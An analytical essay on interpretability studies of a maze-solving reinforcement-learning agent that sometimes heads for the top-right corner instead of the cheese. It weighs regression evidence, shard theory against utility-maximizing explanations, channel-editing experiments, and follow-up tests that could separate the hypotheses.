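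Researchers would also have to choose which network to edit. In one recent experiment, DreamerV3-type agents learned several tasks in sequence, keeping all their old experience for replay. The world model could still distinguish rewarding from unrewarding situations in the old tasks, but the actor no longer performed them. The experiment had only three training runs per condition, but it suggests that an agent can retain information about a reward after it stops pursuing that reward. Editing the world model's state could therefore have quite different effects at the decision square from editing the actor.

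If the commenter was right about the 99 per cent success rate, the agent would miss in only about 50 of 5,000 mazes with a decision square. With so few misses to analyse, the study would have to rely on first-move probabilities.

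## From a predictive feature to a claim about goals

The regression predicts whether the mouse will get the cheese, but Mini and colleagues also use it to argue about the kind of goals the mouse has. Their argument rests on the straight-line distance to the cheese. This distance predicts the outcome even after controlling for path distance, but it shouldn't matter to an agent that simply maximizes discounted reward.

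Peli Grietzer and Turner prefer to describe the mouse's behaviour in terms of shards, the context-dependent drives of shard theory. In training, moving toward the cheese led to reward almost only when the cheese was close to both the mouse and the top right. They suspect that the cheese attracts the mouse more strongly in a new maze the more that maze resembles training in each of these respects. They call this hypothesis underdeveloped and acknowledge that a simple but clever utility function might predict the mouse's choices just as well.

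### What a simple discounter would do

Suppose an agent gives the cheese a fixed value R₁ and the corner a fixed value R₂, and discounts both by a factor γ for each step of delay. At a fork d₁ steps from the cheese and d₂ steps from the corner, the two options are worth

V₁ = R₁ × γ^(d₁)

V₂ = R₂ × γ^(d₂)

A perfect maximizer always picks the larger. The mouse's choices are partly random, so suppose instead that the agent picks each option with a probability proportional to V^β, where a larger β means more consistent choices. Then

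log [P(cheese) / P(corner)] = β × log(R₁ / R₂) + β × log(1/γ) × (d₂ − d₁)

An extra step to the cheese lowers the log-odds by exactly as much as an extra step to the corner raises them, and no other property of the maze affects them.

The equal weights depend on how randomness enters the agent's choices. If the agent exponentiates V₁ and V₂ themselves, the distance to each goal gets a weight roughly proportional to that goal's value, as long as discounting is slight. The weights still have opposite signs, and straight-line distance still has no effect.

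We can't tell from the published fits whether the weights are equal. In the four-feature fit, the coefficients are +1.099 on the path from the cheese to the corner and −1.211 on the path from the fork to the cheese. Because the first path contains the second, the weights would be equal and opposite if the first path's standard deviation were about 1.8 times the second's. That ratio is plausible, but the team didn't publish the standard deviations.

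The discount in training is also too weak to explain the mouse's sensitivity to distance. With γ = 0.999, a goal loses only 0.1 per cent of its value per step. If the cheese were worth 10 per cent more than the corner, a perfect maximizer would go for the cheese unless it was more than 95 steps farther away than the corner. If the corner were worth 10 per cent more, the maximizer would almost never go for the cheese. The mouse often goes for each, so this discount could explain its choices only if the two values were nearly identical. A trained agent may discount more steeply than its training did, but then we would also need to explain why.

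### A discounter that misjudges distance

Of the three features, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese bears most directly on the team's argument, but it is also the least stable. It added nothing to accuracy in the second batch of mazes. Mini and colleagues treat its influence on the mouse as established in their main text, but are "more cautious" about it in an appendix. Turner later said he would not have made the effect a headline result of the March report.

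Even a solid effect would rule out only an agent that discounts by path length and measures that length exactly. The network has to estimate path lengths from a picture, and its estimates may be imperfect. Suppose it gives 70 per cent of the weight to the actual path and 30 per cent to the typical path for cheese at that straight-line distance. Two pieces of cheese are each 20 steps away, but one is closer in a straight line. The typical path is 10 steps at the closer one's straight-line distance and 20 steps at the other's. The agent estimates 17 steps for the closer piece and 20 for the other, so it prefers the closer piece, although it discounts only by steps. A regression on its choices would give both distances negative coefficients, as it does for the mouse.

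This kind of error is quite plausible for a convolutional network, because each layer passes information only between neighbouring parts of the picture. Halfway through the mouse's network, a pixel in the top-left corner can affect only 25 of the 256 activations in a channel. Turner thinks such networks can't easily represent a search for a path.

An experiment could test whether the network misjudges paths or whether visual closeness itself triggers the pursuit of cheese. If the network misjudges paths, straight-line distance should matter less when the route is easy to trace, as in a corridor without junctions. If visual closeness is the trigger, the effect of straight-line distance should remain.

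### Who predicted the effect?

Turner predicted the straight-line effect before the project began. That counts in its favour because the team went on to try eleven features, some of which could look useful by chance. However, the same reasoning about shards led the team to expect that the agent would be more likely to choose the cheese at a fork near the training region, and the March model's coefficient had the opposite sign.

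The straight-line prediction also wasn't unique to shard theory. The team invited readers to forecast the results before publishing them. One forecaster, who had talked to the team and may have picked up hints, expected straight-line distance from the cheese to matter instead of path distance. Another gave a 70 per cent chance that cheese closer in a straight line would attract the mouse more, with the other distances held fixed. If the effect had a 70 per cent chance of appearing without shards and a 90 per cent chance with them, finding it would multiply the odds for shards by less than 1.3.

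### A utility that pays for being near the corner

The coefficient on the cheese's distance from the corner is stronger evidence against a discounter with two fixed values. It is large and has the same sign in all thirteen networks, but the discounter's formula has no term for this distance.

The three-feature model leaves out the fork's distance from the corner, but that omission can't explain the effect. When the cheese is far from the corner, the fork probably tends to be far from it too, and a distant fork makes a discounter more likely to choose the cheese. If the cheese's distance from the corner were standing in for the fork's, its coefficient should therefore be positive. It is negative, and becomes more negative when the model includes a measure of the fork's distance.

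Grietzer and Turner, though, describe a single utility function that might produce the same pattern as several drives. On every turn, the agent gains more utility the closer it is to the top right, and reaching the cheese adds a fixed amount. The agent discounts the future and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode.

For this agent, the cheese is a detour on the way to the corner. If the cheese is d steps from the fork, the trip there and back delays its arrival at the corner by 2d steps. With slight discounting, the detour costs roughly

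2d × (payment at the corner − payment near the cheese)

The agent takes the detour if the cheese is worth more than what the agent loses by going out of its way. That loss is larger when the branch is longer or farther from the corner. The team is most confident in these two effects.

How well this works depends on how the reward declines with distance from the corner. If it falls by the same amount for each square of distance D, the agent loses reward in proportion to d × D on a detour of d steps. The agent could then accept a four-step detour and refuse a two-step one, as the mouse does in the team's two example mazes, provided that the refused cheese is more than twice as far from the corner as the accepted cheese. But if the reward is 1/(D + 1), the agent loses 0.80 per step of the detour when the cheese is 4 squares from the corner and 0.95 when it is 20 squares away. Distance from the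 corner would then matter little beyond the first few squares, which fits the mouse's behavior poorly.

Because the utility function multiplies the two distances, path length should matter more when the cheese is far from the corner. Researchers could test this by adding the product of the two distances to the regression. Grietzer and Turner are somewhat sceptical that such a utility function would pass a numerical test, but think the test is worth running.

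### Familiar positions

Vivek Hebbar, a reader of the March report, asked why the cheese's distance from the corner was so important, which surprised him because convolutional layers apply the same filter everywhere in the picture. Another reader replied with the guess about nonlinear relationships, but later explained that the guess was meant to explain the fork's distance from the 5×5 region, not the cheese's distance from the corner.

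Turner was confident that the relationship was real, but not that the network uses this exact measure. Monte MacDiarmid, a member of the team, responded with heat maps of the mouse's success at each offset from the corner. They show a clear but nonlinear pattern, with perfect success in the training region. MacDiarmid noted that the maps aren't direct evidence of a causal effect. They plot raw success rates, and mazes with distant cheese may also be larger or have longer paths.

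Another reply in the thread pointed out that Hebbar's reasoning would make it just as surprising that the mouse tends to go to the top right at all. The network can treat different parts of the picture differently because, after the last convolutional layer, its activations go into a layer with a separate weight for every position. It can therefore respond strongly to cheese in one place and weakly in another without computing any distance.

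The network may simply have learned a reliable response to cheese in familiar positions and a less reliable one elsewhere. The heat maps fit this explanation fairly well. In the regression, such a pattern would look the same as a drive that strengthens near the corner.

### The direction of the branch

The direction of the branch could also account for some of the effect. This is a conjecture from the geometry of the mazes, and Mini and colleagues don't discuss it. When the cheese is near the corner, the branch to it probably starts upward or to the right more often than when the cheese is far away. A mouse that favours those directions anyway would then reach cheese near the corner more often, even if that cheese attracted it no more strongly than cheese elsewhere.

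Training could easily produce such a habit, because the mouse always started at the bottom left and the cheese was always at the top right. One forecaster similarly expected the network to be worse at reaching cheese below or to the left of the mouse, because it had little practice moving in those directions.

To see how much this might explain, suppose the mouse takes the branch to the cheese 80 per cent of the time when that branch starts up or right, and 50 per cent of the time when it starts down or left. Suppose 90 per cent of branches to cheese near the corner start up or right, compared with half of those to distant cheese. The mouse then takes the branch 77 per cent of the time for near cheese and 65 per cent for distant cheese, a difference of about 0.6 in log-odds. The three-feature model implies a larger difference in log-odds, 2.8, between cheese one standard deviation nearer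 than average and cheese one standard deviation farther.

In this example, direction explains about a fifth of the effect. Even a mouse that took every branch up or right and none down or left would produce a difference of only 2.2. So direction probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but it could be inflating the coefficient. Adding a column for the first step toward the cheese would show how much.

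### Mazes without walls

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, an independent follow-up on the same network, offers some evidence against a general habit of going up and right. It put the mouse in mazes without walls or cheese and plotted its preferred direction at every square. The mouse clearly preferred the upper-right corner only near the edges and other corners, and had no distinct preference in the middle. But these mazes are unlike any in training, and the mouse may behave differently among walls.

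Adding cheese changed the mouse's behaviour markedly near the cheese and hardly at all far from it. The study presents this as support for the straight-line effect. However, in a maze without walls, path distance is the horizontal plus the vertical separation, so it largely rises and falls with straight-line distance. In one analysis, the study moved the mouse diagonally away from the cheese, so the path was always about 1.41 times as long as the straight line. The results fit a response to distance, but they can't show whether the mouse responds to path distance or straight-line distance.

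The study also trained probes, simple models that read a particular fact from the network's activations. In most layers, the probes detected almost perfectly whether the maze contained cheese, wherever the mouse was. So the network seems to register distant cheese even when the cheese barely affects its actions. The cheese's effect on later layers grew as the mouse approached, especially in the fully connected layer just before the outputs. These results all come from mazes without walls, so the network may not register cheese as reliably when there are walls.

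### Motivation or belief?

One dispute about the eleven cheese-tracking channels is whether they register where the cheese is or make the mouse pursue it. A reader asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese rather than its belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change an agent's beliefs but need not change its motives. The resampling experiments fit the reader's interpretation, since they were meant to make the mouse act as if its cheese had moved.

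Grietzer replied that several channels record the cheese's position, but that each seems to start a computation that encourages cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. There is some evidence for this, since editing channel 88 steers the mouse much as editing channel 55 does, but editing channel 42 has an effect more confined to certain parts of the maze.

Turner's answer was more about the meaning of "motivation". He uses the word for the whole computation that attracts the mouse to the cheese, including the part that records where the cheese is. He argued that any motivation must eventually reduce to simple operations, none of which will look like a motive by itself.

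The reader agreed, but thought the distinction would matter in more capable agents. If an agent makes complicated plans, editing its beliefs won't reliably produce a chosen kind of behaviour, such as petting all the cats it meets. The reader would reserve "values" for the parts of an agent that allow such control. Turner agreed that editing beliefs wouldn't give that control, and said he was mainly interested in how training builds motivations.

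The dispute is partly about wording, but the two interpretations can lead to different predictions. Editing a belief about the cheese's position should change where the mouse goes but not how far it will walk for cheese. Editing a motive should change that distance, even if the cheese stays in the same place. The published edits to the cheese-tracking channels mostly change the destination, so "belief" better describes what they have established. Setting channel 55 to zero did slightly weaken cheese-seeking, but losing one of several records of the cheese's position could have the same effect.

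### Priorities along the route

Grietzer and Turner weakly suspect that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a maze. The regression can't test this, because it uses only one choice per maze. They point out that an agent with shifting priorities and an agent with a fixed but unusual utility function could behave identically at the decision square.

The network's action probabilities at other squares could help. Along the path between the cheese and the corner, one direction leads to the cheese and the other to the corner, so the network has to choose between the goals at every square. At squares off this path, both goals require the same move toward it. In the seven-by-seven example maze, the path has 11 squares between the cheese and the corner, which gives 11 measurements instead of one.

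Each step toward the corner takes the mouse one step farther from the cheese. The simple discounter's log-odds of moving toward the cheese should therefore fall by the same amount, 2β × log(1/γ), at every step, so they can change from favouring the cheese to favouring the corner only once.

Corridors that bend back toward the cheese would be a particularly good test. As the mouse follows one toward the corner, the path back to the cheese gets longer while the straight-line distance gets shorter. A simple discounter should become steadily more likely to continue. A mouse that responds to visual closeness might turn around, and so might a discounter that misjudges path lengths. The network has no memory, so an earlier decision can't affect the result.

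The March report includes arrow plots of mazes in which the mouse goes to the cheese from nearby and toward the top from nearly everywhere else. A single switch like this is compatible with fixed priorities. A preference that switched back and forth along the path would be much better evidence for the team's suspicion.

### A narrow training set-up

The commenter who proposed the DreamerV3 experiment doubted that the mouse's behaviour reveals much about trained agents in general. The distances are useful predictors only because the mouse often misses the cheese, and the commenter thought a small change in training would prevent most misses. For example, the cheese could appear on 25 fixed squares scattered around the maze instead of the 25 squares in one corner. The commenter also expected that, as agents become more capable, treating them as pursuing a single goal would predict their behaviour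 better than treating them as collections of shards.

Turner replied that the network is capable enough for its task, since it gets the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so does a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Ulisse Mini retrained networks with the same architecture and found similar behaviour. Turner also rejected part of the contrast, because an agent made of shards can still choose actions by their predicted consequences. He doubts only that it pursues one fixed objective in every situation.

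The most relevant evidence comes from the networks with wider training regions. Turner found that even the 15×15 network sometimes goes to the top right instead of the cheese, although its training region covers all of any maze up to that size. He therefore expected the behaviour to persist under many small changes in training, but conceded that training on 25 scattered squares might well produce something closer to a general cheese-seeker.

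The regressions partly support Turner. The 15×15 network's coefficient on the cheese's distance from the corner is about average for the thirteen networks. However, that regression combines mazes where the training region covers every square with larger mazes where the cheese can still be outside that region.

Researchers could refit the model using only mazes of up to 15×15 squares, with first-move probabilities as the outcome because misses would be rare. If cheese far from the corner still attracted this network less, unfamiliar positions couldn't be the reason, and the objection would be much weaker. If the effect disappeared, the mouse's context-dependent goals would look more like a consequence of where the cheese was during training than a general feature of trained agents.
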